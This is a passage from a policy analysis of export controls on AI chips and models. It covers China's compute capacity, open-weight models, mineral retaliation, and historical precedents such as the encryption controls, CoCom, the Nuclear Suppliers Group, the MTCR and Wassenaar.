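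Distillation leaks capabilities that a denial coalition is trying to keep from its rivals. But it could help rivals maintain a shared limit by reducing the lasting lead that one of them could gain by cheating. This would work only if the cheater let others use its stronger model.

### Open weights and the gap that remains

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so users don't need to steal or distill the models. Chinese developers now publish the strongest open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may be unusually sensitive to price, so the 61 percent figure probably overstates Chinese models' share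 of all AI use.

The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026. The table gives some of the results that Woodward and Rogoyski report.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a browser component that let the attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
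| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the network attack. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the table shows. The open model, Kimi K3, had safeguards of its own, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In practice it was therefore closer to its competitors than its scores indicate.

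Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap on such tasks is real but narrowing. On the full browser test, which also counts less severe outcomes, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the strongest closed ones, so an order like the one in June can delay wide access to a new ability, but probably not for long.

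### The encryption controls of the 1990s

American officials had already tried to stop the spread of software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export it only with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by such a key in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Software sold inside the United States could use 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many values.

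Strong encryption was already available abroad by then. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and people copied it over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies were losing sales to some of these products, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls.

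According to Hoefer, the disputes of that decade established that a government can control intangible code. US controls nevertheless failed because foreign programmers could obtain or write equivalent software. Open-weight models present the same difficulty. Anyone who downloads one can copy it any number of times, and a US licensing office has no authority over a Chinese company that publishes its own work.

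A copy of a large AI model is harder to use than a copy of PGP, which ran on a home computer. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of data-centre chips just to hold its weights at one byte per parameter, and many more to serve a large number of people. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, whereas a competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of a published model a country runs and how soon its developers train a better one. Users of closed models, unlike users of PGP, never receive a copy that they could pass on.

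This advantage could shrink. If developers halved the memory needed for a given level of ability every year, for example, a model as capable as Kimi K3 would fit on about one H100 in five years. A control on large data centres would then do little to stop people from using such a model, though it could still slow the training of stronger ones.

### What China can restrict

The Chinese government could probably stop Moonshot from publishing its weights, though the American government cannot. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The regulator can fine or suspend a company that breaks the rules, and the state holds "golden shares" (small stakes with special powers)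 in some leading AI firms.

The filing rules apply to services for people in mainland China. They do not directly cover a developer that uploads weights to a foreign website without offering a service at home. Beijing could restrict such uploads under its export law by adding the weights of frontier models to its list of restricted technologies. It added algorithms for personalised recommendations in 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's American business.

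So far Beijing has had good reasons not to restrict open-weight releases. They win foreign users for Chinese companies, especially when Washington has just shown that it can withdraw an American model overnight. They also let Chinese developers build on one another's work while chips are scarce. A serious attack on Chinese banks or power stations with a Chinese open-weight model might outweigh these benefits. Beijing could then require a licence for the next release, though this would not affect weights already published.

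## How the target adapts and retaliates

Besides smuggling, a country under an embargo can learn to make the withheld goods, manage without them, or withhold something the suppliers need. The Soviet Union copied Western technology slowly and sold little that the West could not buy elsewhere. China copies faster and dominates the world's supply of several minerals, so CoCom's record may overstate what an embargo on China can achieve.

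### Did CoCom work?

*Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from competing with the West as a military equal. Assessments are more favorable if the aim was the more modest one of keeping a Western lead in military technology. Philip Hanson, a British economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint because it delayed Soviet progress. In 1978, Maurice Mountain estimated that the West led by two to five years in electronics, and he gave the controls some credit for this. In 1982, however, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons.

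These judgements are compatible, since an embargo can delay a rival by years but by less than its designers hoped. But none of them separates the embargo's effect from the Soviet economy's failings. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", yet their archival evidence shows that the Soviet Union wasted much of the equipment it did obtain.

The Soviet chemical industry helps separate the two causes because it could buy Western equipment legally. British companies sold it whole plants, and Hanson found that these purchases left the industry dependent on further imports instead of teaching it to manage alone. Managers at one plant made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. If chemicals lagged without much of an embargo, the embargo cannot be the whole reason that electronics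 lagged. It may still have added to the delay in electronics, where Western products changed much faster.

### Why Soviet factories copied slowly

Economists call the ability to use foreign technology "absorption". After a factory gets a machine, it has to find suitable materials and spare parts, train its workers and change its routines. Other factories have to copy that factory before the wider economy gains much.

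Soviet central planning discouraged each of these steps. A manager's main task was to meet an output quota, and stopping a production line to install a new process put the quota at risk. A Western manager might take that risk to win customers from a competitor, but a Soviet manager had no competitors and sold to whichever buyers the planners named. If the new process needed a purer chemical or a better valve, the factory could not simply order one from another industry, because planners allocated supplies and industries had few direct links.

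The Soviet armed forces got priority for money, equipment and scientists, and their engineers innovated reasonably well. But little of what they learned reached civilian factories, and civilian industry had few advances to offer the military. In the West, by contrast, consumers paid for much of the progress in chips that armies later used.

The historian Chris Miller argues that copying itself kept the Soviet Union behind. If the performance of Western chips doubled every two years and Soviet engineers needed six years to reproduce a Western factory, even a perfect copy would open making chips with one-eighth the performance of the latest Western ones.

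### Why Chinese companies do better

Chinese companies compete for customers at home and abroad, and many suppliers compete to serve them. Beijing long required foreign investors to transfer technology. Lind and Mastanduno write that China now accounts for about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 percent of its lithium-ion battery supply. According to Galeev and Sastry, Chinese recruiters have also attracted specialists from ASML and TSMC, whereas the Soviet Union had to rely on rare arrivals such as Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who helped build its computer industry.

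Huawei offers better evidence about embargoes than solar cells and batteries do, because no coalition was trying to keep those technologies from China. After the United States cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips, the company built 5G base stations with 28-nanometre chips instead of the banned 7-nanometre ones (a smaller number means a newer process). In 2023 it released the Mate 60 phone, which had a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

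SMIC makes such processors with older deep-ultraviolet machines instead of extreme-ultraviolet ones, printing the finest layers in several exposures. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment, so fewer of the chips work. SMIC bought many of these machines before the Dutch controls took effect, and has also used them to make 5-nanometre chips.

China has some Soviet-style waste. Galeev and Sastry note that companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently. Beijing has responded with a "unified national market" policy, meant to stop provinces from working against one another.

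### Chinese computing power in 2026

Chinese companies also stockpiled Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips while they could, ordering more than $5 billion worth for 2023 and 2024. A stockpile delays the effect of the controls, but the chips age, and China's own factories have to replace them.

Memory is the tightest limit on those factories. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte, and this advantage is growing. The last row of the table shows the product of the two gaps.

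| Huawei's chips as a fraction of Nvidia's | 2026 | 2028 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 1/73 | 1/11 |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | About 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Total computing power produced | About 1/210 | 1/99 |

Relative to Nvidia's, Huawei's memory supply grows almost sevenfold but its output only about doubles, because SMIC is still limited to 5- to 7-nanometre processes while TSMC advances to newer ones. If Huawei's relative output kept doubling every two years, it would match Nvidia's around 2040. Huawei hopes to do better by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built this way will not arrive until 2030. While memory is so scarce, higher SMIC output would add few usable AI chips.

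These fractions describe new production and understate China's existing stock, partly because its companies could buy foreign memory until December 2024 and already own many Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site uses Huawei's older Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which together are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts its capacity at about 7 percent of that of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet if Horinger's chips worked together as well as H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 36 days, so the site is large enough to exceed the thresholds that governments have considered for frontier AI.

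DeepSeek already uses Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips to serve the public. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on these chips. According to DeepSeek's own figures, reported in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin and then received about 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens.

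DeepSeek also reported that each chip handled 929,600 input tokens a second. But the system had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of that input, so each chip processed about 26,000 new tokens a second. The figures show that Huawei's chips can run a finished model well, but not whether they can train a new one.

The evidence on training is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) consider Huawei's software already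 mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

### A smaller lag than the chips suggest

The best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones, a smaller gap than one would expect from the difference in computing power. Five American companies own about eight times as much compute as all Chinese companies together, on the central estimate that includes smuggled chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading developer's compute and the efficiency of its methods together improve fivefold a year. A developer with an eighth of the compute would be about 15 months behind.

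The difference may arise because Chinese developers learn from published research and from American models' answers, and because they rent chips abroad, which the ownership figures leave out. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that IFP had forecast that overseas rental would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 percent. Washington is now trying to close both routes, so the lag could grow even if Chinese engineers keep improving. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that some people in the industry had already sounded cautious in January.

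### Does scarcity speed up innovation?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories work around hardware limits instead of being held back by them. It attributes DeepSeek's cheap and capable models to better memory management and synthetic training data, not to the best chips. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the controls may even be accelerating Chinese innovation. An executive in Taiwan's chip industry told them that the controls would force China "to become even more creative".

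The partnership between Huawei and DeepSeek is good evidence for this view. Shan and Patel explain that Huawei needed a leading laboratory to prove the worth of its chips, and DeepSeek needed compute for its models that it could not buy. DeepSeek's engineers therefore wrote software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and in September 2026 they released Ascend versions of six programming tools that other Chinese developers can use. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do this work if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

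The opposing argument is that efficiency does not replace compute. Once DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the computation needed for a given result, American developers can halve theirs too, and their advantage in chips is as large as before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that China's demand for compute is growing exponentially, so its shortage will worsen. It estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

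China set up its main chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the American chip rules. Supporters of the scarcity argument also tend to credit the controls with this investment campaign, but Beijing would have paid for factories anyway. The controls probably did make Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips.

### Chips that Beijing would not let in

In January 2026 the United States offered China some relief from this scarcity by starting to review H200 sales case by case instead of presuming refusal. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July an American official told Congress that very few of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

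China was restricting the imports itself. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips in Hong Kong would equal almost a third of the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

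The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have sold the rest, or the count may be too high. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume, without explaining why.

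The episode partly supports each argument. The companies wanted the chips, and some buyers paid smugglers up to twice the manufacturer's price, so both evidently felt short of compute. Beijing deliberately created scarcity because it judged that, at least for now, a protected market for Huawei was worth more than the compute Chinese companies were giving up.

Better evidence may come from the remote-access rule of November 2026, which affects Chinese developers unequally. Moonshot has relied heavily on chips abroad, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips. If compute matters most, Moonshot's releases should slow, as people familiar with the company expect, and its models should fall further behind. If scarcity mainly forces engineers to work better, Moonshot should recover within a release or two. The comparison will be imperfect because American companies are restricting distillation at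 the same time, so any slowdown at Moonshot might come partly from losing their models' answers as training data.

Another useful measure is how much compute each side uses to reach the same score on tests that developers have not seen. If Chinese developers still needed less compute after the methods became public, that would support the scarcity argument. So would Chinese companies choosing Huawei's chips for training when they were free to import Nvidia's.

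Both arguments may turn out to be right over different periods. Controls can reduce the compute available to China this year and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in fifteen years. A government should care mostly about the near-term reduction in compute if it expects the decisive advances in AI within a few years, and more about China's chip industry if it expects a contest as long as the Cold War.

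### Minerals as a weapon

The Soviet Union had little to retaliate with. In 1949 it cut its exports of manganese and chromium ores, which American steelmakers needed, but the steelmakers found other suppliers. China is harder to replace. According to The Straits Times, it produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and about 80 percent of its natural graphite. Other countries have ore too, so China's strength lies mostly in refining. They could build refineries, but that takes years, and investors know that China could cut its prices once the new plants opened.

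China has used this position in step with American chip policy.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens its chip controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and halts sales of Nvidia's H20 | Requires licences for some rare earths |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Relaxes its mineral controls |
| October–November 2025 | Agrees to a trade truce | Widens its rare-earth controls, then suspends the wider version |
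| January 2026 | Begins to consider H200 sales | Later restricts H200 imports |
| November 2026 | Controls chips for overseas data centres that serve China | Threatens countermeasures but extends its suspensions |

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, including those in missiles and electric motors. China greatly widened the scope of its rare earth controls in October 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It claimed authority over some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. This mirrors the American minimum-content rule, but with a far lower threshold.

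Allies are also exposed to retaliation. China has warned South Korean companies not to supply American military contractors with equipment containing its rare earths, and Lind and Mastanduno find that fear of retaliation is the main argument in Germany against a tougher line. The threat can influence even a government whose companies sell very little to China.

Each use of export controls also weakens them, because it encourages buyers to find other suppliers. American chip controls gave DeepSeek a reason to work with Huawei, and Chinese mineral controls give American companies a reason to pay for gallium from elsewhere. China therefore gains more from threatening to stop exports than from stopping them for long.

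### The H20 exchange and the truce

The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After the halt, Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion from one quarter to the next, and Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that the company sold none in China in the quarter that ended that July. Washington reportedly lifted the halt in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the reversal.

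The wider truce followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea that autumn. China suspended for a year its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony and its October rare-earth controls. The United States postponed for a year a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

On 9 November 2026 China extended most of its side of the trade truce with the United States to 10 January 2027. Under the terms reported in AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a 24 percent tariff on American goods remains suspended and a 10 percent tariff stays in place. China also continues to suspend some mineral controls, port fees on American-linked ships and measures against 27 American companies.

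A week later Washington announced the remote-access rule. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' "important consensus" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure goes further.

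The truce therefore survives, but only for weeks at a time. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity, which could lead to new tariffs, was due to finish by the end of the year.

### When a security control has a price

An export control meant to deny technology works best if the target expects it to last, but one meant to win concessions works only if the government imposing it is willing to lift it. Washington has used the same chip controls for both purposes. Lind and Mastanduno think that trading the controls for concessions compromises the security aim, and they give the H20 chip as an example.

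China can respond to chip controls by restricting mineral exports, then offering to ease those restrictions in exchange for relief. If this works, Beijing has a reason to introduce more mineral controls. Including chip limits in a truce also makes them harder to update, because they need frequent revision and China can treat each revision as a breach, as it did in November.

Allies also have reason to doubt the security case for the controls. The United States asks the Netherlands to give up ASML's sales to China while it negotiates over Nvidia's sales there. Chatham House complains that Washington's reversals leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. A draft American rule of early 2026 would have made foreign companies' largest chip purchases depend on investment in the United States. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) quotes Saif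 Khan, a former Biden official, who feared the government meant to use the rule as leverage over allies. The administration withdrew the draft in March.

Money can also change the government's own incentives. Nvidia's H200s bound for China had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25 percent tariff. Quarterly sales of $2.4 billion could bring the Treasury about $600 million. The tariff rewards the government for allowing a sale, whereas the payments (t) in the supplier model reward refusing one.

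Frequent reversals may be worse for the embargo than a steady policy of either allowing or banning sales, because Chinese companies can stock up while sales are allowed and have another reason to move to Huawei when sales stop. The Fudan article suggests that limited sales could slow this move and keep Chinese developers dependent on imported chips, but that works only if Beijing lets the chips in.

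Trading away a control can be reasonable. The H20 reversal helped restore mineral supplies that American manufacturers needed, and China bought fewer of the chips than critics had feared. The H200 was a larger concession because it has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance.

Both governments have kept some restrictions in place. China suspended only its general ban, and its ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The performance ceiling for American case-by-case review still excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. China's restriction depends on who the buyer is, so it can stay the same as technology improves, while the American one depends on a performance threshold that Washington has already raised once.

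## Regimes with rivals as members

CoCom's members were allied against the Soviet Union, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) included the Soviet Union as a founding member and admitted China in 2004. This makes the NSG the closest precedent for an agreement with China to limit AI. Its members have restrained their nuclear sales for half a century, though they held no full meeting for thirteen years and have made large exceptions for friendly countries.

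### Kissinger's secret meeting

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without any inspections, and the United States had provided the reactor's heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) traces what he did next through State Department records.

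The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 already required its members to sell nuclear equipment only under safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But this requirement did not explicitly cover know-how, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty. American officials feared that other suppliers would ignore the rules if France could undercut them by selling the same goods without requiring inspections.

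Kissinger did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a danger that threatened many other countries too. His advisers offered him a choice between a well-publicised conference of many states and a "low visibility" meeting of the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries. He chose the small meeting, probably because a smaller group of governments could agree more easily.

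He and his advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should be included from the start. It did not yet export much nuclear technology, but it had co-sponsored the treaty and had been careful with its sales. The Americans wondered how it would react to being the only communist state among American allies. They could reassure it that the first group would be the "nucleus" of a larger one with room for Soviet allies, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976. By December 1974 the Soviets had agreed to attend, as had Britain and Canada.

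The Soviet Union, America's main rival, had agreed to join the nuclear suppliers' group, but France, an American ally, had not. France could stop the group from forming, because West Germany would join only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to join without France. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves in which the others would isolate them. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), drawing on British archives, adds that they specifically wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom.

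In April 1975 Kissinger assured France in writing that the nuclear suppliers' group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would stay informal and confidential. French officials had predicted that such a group would settle for whatever its least willing member would accept, and George Vest, who led the American effort, conceded that this was "the nature of such activities". The seven governments met in London a few days later.

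### The rule France refused

By the end of 1975 the group had a list of nuclear materials and equipment whose sale would "trigger" safeguards. Members also agreed on physical security, resale, and restraint in selling technology for enrichment, which can turn uranium into bomb material, and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

The suppliers could not agree on how much of a buyer's nuclear industry inspectors should see. Under "project" safeguards, a country had to open only the facilities it imported and the material they produced, so it could build a separate bomb plant without inspection. Full-scope safeguards would require a country to open all its nuclear facilities before it could buy anything on the list.

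Stewart found that before the September 1975 meeting, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would follow France. But France saw the rule as a way to impose the treaty's obligations on countries that had declined to sign. Britain explored "contamination" as a compromise, under which any plant that handled inspected material would also become open to inspection. Canada kept pressing for the full rule. The United States had included the full rule in its first proposal but stayed out of the argument to avoid isolating France.

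A majority vote would have passed the rule in 1975, but France might have walked out and taken West Germany and Japan with it. These were the suppliers whose sales worried Washington most. France was planning to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and West Germany had a large deal with Brazil. The three countries accepted weaker rules because they were promised that decisions would be made by consensus, and the Americans dealt with the two contracts separately.

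The group also set no controls on dual-use goods, which officials called "grey areas", and made no lasting arrangement for exchanging information about suspicious buyers or handling new cases.

### Thirteen years without a full meeting

The whole group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union had wanted to continue, but France objected that developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them. The Carter administration had meanwhile made reprocessing its priority and started a separate international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the American official responsible, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

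Pakistan was already exploiting the gap. The engineer A. Q. Khan had given it centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment company, and was buying parts from URENCO's suppliers. By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, which control the frequency of the current driving an electric motor. Factories use inverters widely, but centrifuges need unusually high-frequency models, which were not on the NSG's list.

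In October 1978 Britain decided to control inverters, although a trade official worried about the effect on ordinary exports. There was no meeting at which to raise the matter, so Britain approached other governments one at a time, choosing five countries that it believed made inverters and six that it believed might. Pakistan had working centrifuges that same year.

Britain did not approach the Soviet Union, although its officials thought Moscow was generally tough on proliferation. Their main aim in Pakistan was to keep the country from moving closer to the Soviets, and they did not want to give Moscow an opening. This is in some tension with Stewart's judgement that Cold War politics were not a significant barrier within the group. The two blocs still wrote rules together, but their rivalry limited what one side would tell the other about a current case.

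Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods if it had kept meeting. Such controls might have come too late for Pakistan, which had its designs by the mid-1970s and was buying quickly. The argument is stronger for Iraq, which spent much of the 1980s acquiring dual-use equipment for a secret weapons programme. Iraq had signed the NPT, so it was formally a legitimate customer.

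The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme around the time of the 1991 Gulf War brought the suppliers back together. A working group drafted a dual-use list covering 67 categories of goods in only four meetings over nine months, and the members adopted it in April 1992. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear sales, which France had first refused to accept seventeen years earlier.

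Iraq was one of several reasons for the common rule on full-scope safeguards. France had decided to join the NPT, partly because its policy of standing apart made less sense after the Cold War, and so it no longer objected. The United States, Germany and others already demanded such safeguards individually, so the rule put no new restriction on them and removed a disadvantage for their exporters.

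The 1992 arrangement also dealt with free riding. Members began to notify one another when they refused a dual-use licence, and promised not to approve the same sale without first consulting the government that had refused it. A supplier that turned a buyer away could therefore be more confident that a competitor would not take the order. However, the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that members report refusals but need not report approvals, so other members do not learn of a doubtful sale that a government allows at the first request.

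### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

The new rule exempted existing contracts and, in exceptional cases, supplies that a reactor needed for safety. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a history by an American non-profit, Russia cited safety when it sold India nuclear fuel, and both Russia and China kept honouring old contracts with India and Pakistan.

The United States then asked for a far larger exception. India had never signed the NPT and was keeping part of its nuclear programme for weapons, but Washington wanted it as a strategic partner, partly to balance China. India offered to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors. On 6 September 2008 the NSG, which had been formed because of an Indian nuclear test, waived the full-scope rule for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had resisted, and any of them could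 have blocked the waiver, but they settled for minor changes. The most important was a reference to India's own statement on its testing moratorium and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

China supplied reactors to Pakistan without asking the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exemption. When it joined the group in June 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma and had just signed a contract for a second. By 2010 it planned to supply two more there, and said an earlier agreement covered them. According to NTI, the sale was not on the agenda of the group's annual meeting that year. In 2013 the United States objected to another pair of Chinese reactors, near Karachi, but China supplied them anyway. All four have since started up.

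These reactors are under IAEA inspection, but China ignored the requirement that Pakistan also open its weapons plants, the part of the rule meant to discourage bomb programmes. The Indian waiver made it harder for Washington to complain, but it cannot fully explain China's conduct, since China's nuclear trade with Pakistan began before the waiver. The United States and China each valued a friend in South Asia above the rule, and each could expect much of the resulting trouble to fall on others. In the supplier model, this means a low or even negative share of the harm.

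The consensus rule, which Kissinger had assured France would apply, also let China respond to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India. Since 2016 China has led the opposition to India's membership in the group, and in 2019 it insisted that India must sign the NPT first.

### China and the missile regime

China has never belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members promise to refuse almost all sales of missiles above its range and payload limits. The United States bargained with China for a series of promises instead. In the late 1980s China had sold long-range missiles to Saudi Arabia, and it then began supplying Pakistan with the shorter-range M-11 or its components. The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 and lifted them the next year, after China promised in writing to observe the MTCR's guidelines. In 1993 the United States imposed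 new sanctions over shipments to Pakistan.

This second dispute was partly about how to read the limit. China put the M-11's range at about 280 km, just short of the 300 km threshold, but that was with an 800 kg payload. The missile would fly further with a lighter warhead. In October 1994 China accepted that a missile counted if it had the "inherent capability" to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever range its maker advertised, and the United States again lifted its sanctions. The same question arises when a chipmaker slows down an AI chip to fit the rules, if a buyer can restore the lost performance.

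In 2000 China went further and promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In return, the United States agreed to resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. China published its own missile control list in 2002 and applied to join the MTCR in 2004. SIPRI records that China's applications to the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group all stalled because members still worried about Chinese exports, and that China then lost interest.

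Sanctions and rewards moved China from openly selling missiles to adopting a written export-control law. They did much less to stop sales of components and know-how, for which the United States kept penalising Chinese companies for years. Keeping China out also denied it a veto. It is hard to know whether membership would have made China a more careful exporter, but Russia's record inside the regimes gives little reason to expect it.

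### Russia's vetoes at Wassenaar

The governments that replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 1990s meant to include Russia. They wanted to remove obstacles to its trade in high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They also wrote into the founding document that the arrangement would "not be directed against any state or group of states", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation finds that membership did not make Russia more cautious about arming unstable regions, and that Russian officials have tended to use the exchange of information to gather intelligence.

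Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked major additions to Wassenaar's lists, including proposals on quantum computers and chipmaking. Brockmann's 2022 review, *The multilateral export control regimes*, explains that the United States, the EU and their partners based their trade restrictions on Russia partly on the regimes' lists. Russia therefore has a plain motive to block new entries, since they might lead to further sanctions against it.

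Yet Russia has not blocked everything. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that all 42 members agreed to change the entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and to remove some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The NSG's members, who include both Russia and Ukraine, could not agree on a public statement in 2022 or 2023, but they tightened their lists slightly in both years. The next year's edition of Brockmann and Héau's review, *The multilateral export control regimes*, lists new controls on processes for making heavy water. The MTCR was the unluckiest, because Russia held its rotating chair when the invasion began. Most members stopped working with the chair, which went ahead with an official visit to Belarus a week later.

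The other Wassenaar members cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and creating one would need Russia's consent. Many have instead used their own laws to adopt the controls that Russia has blocked. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* dates the main steps in 2024: France acted in February, Britain in March, Canada in June, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan within three days of one another in September. The American rule rewards countries that adopt equivalent controls by letting exporters ship them some or all of 24 controlled technologies without an individual licence. Eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls by the time CSIS wrote.

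Separate national lists created a new problem for the EU because goods move freely between member states. A company could send a machine from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. The Commission can add items to the EU's common list to reflect commitments member states have accepted in the regimes, but Russia's veto had kept the disputed items off Wassenaar's list.

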